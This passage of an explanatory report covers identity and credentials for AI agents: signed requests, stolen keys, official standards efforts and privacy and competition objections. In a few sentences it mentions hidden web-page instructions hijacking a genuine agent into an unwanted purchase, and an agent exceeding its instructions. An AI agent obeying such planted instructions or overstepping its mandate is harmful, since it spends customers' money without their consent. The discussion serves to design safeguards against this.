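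Loosemore expects some agents to work inside the customer's own browser, where a service may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. He recommends limits on the action itself, such as spending caps, fresh confirmation and a way to undo it, which protect the service whoever is acting. A bank, for example, would still have the account holder's name, but if the customer insisted that an agent had exceeded its instructions, the bank would have no record of those instructions.

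Self-hosted agents are less of a problem for agent credentials than open-weight image generators are for content marks, because a bank that requires a credential can refuse any agent that identifies itself as one but lacks a credential. A self-hosted agent can also sign its requests, since anyone with a domain name can publish a key directory, whatever model they run.

A scammer can also register a domain name. A site that accepts every valid signature can tell only that the same sender has returned. A site that accepts only signers it knows is better protected but shuts out honest people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a service that issues free website certificates automatically, so that ordinary users could get IDs for their agents. This would make signing cheaper but would not by itself show which signers to trust.

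### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

A thief with a company's private key can sign requests that pass every check. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The company can only remove the key from its directory, and each site goes on accepting it until the site's saved copy of the directory expires, which takes up to 24 hours in the draft's example. A thief could empty many accounts in that time, though the delay is much shorter than in the Nikon case, where a checking tool still accepted a revoked certificate months later. Sites can reduce the risk by fetching the directory again before each large transaction.

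If a bank requires a delegation credential as well as a Web Bot Auth signature, someone who steals an agent's signing key can't spend a customer's money with that key alone. But neither credential helps if hidden instructions on a web page take over a genuine agent, because the signature is valid and the permission may cover a purchase the person never wanted. Spending caps and confirmations still work in that case, so they are worth having even if every agent eventually signs its requests.

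Chan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on weak IDs could lead to false accusations against users who lack the means to defend themselves. They want investigators not to treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence.

### What governments and standards bodies want

Official support for agent identity is growing. In May 2026, Singapore brought together researchers, AI companies and government bodies to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting report lists traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. Each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and narrow credentials that expire and that it can't pass on. Services could then check whom they are dealing with, investigators could link an action to an agent, and someone could step in when an agent malfunctions.

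The principles aren't binding and divide the work among many parties. The model's developer supplies verifiable information about the model, and the agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials. The organisation that deploys the agent manages those credentials, and the cloud company ties them to one computing environment so a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. The group also wants organisations to decide what happens to a credential when an agent keeps running after the user who authorised it has signed out.

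In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and NIST's cybersecurity centre is working on how organisations can identify, authenticate and authorise agents. China is going further towards a central system. A 2026 guide from its cyberspace regulator calls for a registration platform where people can look up who developed an agent, how it was deployed, what it can do and whether it complies with the rules. A national standards committee is drafting a common identity code for agents.

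### Objections to compulsory identity

A central register would make both investigations and surveillance easier. Even an ID without a name can work like a tracking cookie, because sites that see the same ID can combine their data. An agent that runs one person's errands for months could reveal a great deal about them. Chan and colleagues add that a government could force companies to disclose who is behind an ID, and that services might rank users by their agents' histories and wrongly exclude some. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

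Web Bot Auth avoids some of this by identifying services. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual and recommend the standard only for agents whose operators are willing to be identified publicly.

Compulsory IDs could also strengthen companies that are already powerful. Cloudflare helps write the standard, checks signatures for its customers and maintains a list of approved signers. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signing but objects to the list. Companies have to apply, follow Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes them if they become inactive. Agent Community calls this quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web, and both descriptions seem fair. A new agent company could struggle to send enough traffic if sites won't admit it until it is on the list. Cloudflare's new coalition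 on agent identity plans to take its work to the IETF, but Cloudflare hasn't named the members.

A reliable ID also makes it easier for a business to refuse a rival's agent, even one that behaves well. Amazon already blocks Meta's Muse from its shopping site, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others are drafting an open standard for how agents deal with businesses. Even if a standard makes agents recognisable, only competition law or public pressure can make a shop let them in.

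The best answer to these objections is to limit where agents must show an ID. Chan and colleagues think the case is strongest for large payments and for services that contact people, such as telephone and messaging companies. Reading a news site or comparing prices causes little harm that an ID would help remedy, so agents should be able to do both without one. Chan and colleagues would also let agents without IDs use the riskier services, within tighter limits. A telephone company could let an unidentified agent make a few calls a day, enough to book a table but far too few for a scam that depends on reaching thousands of people.
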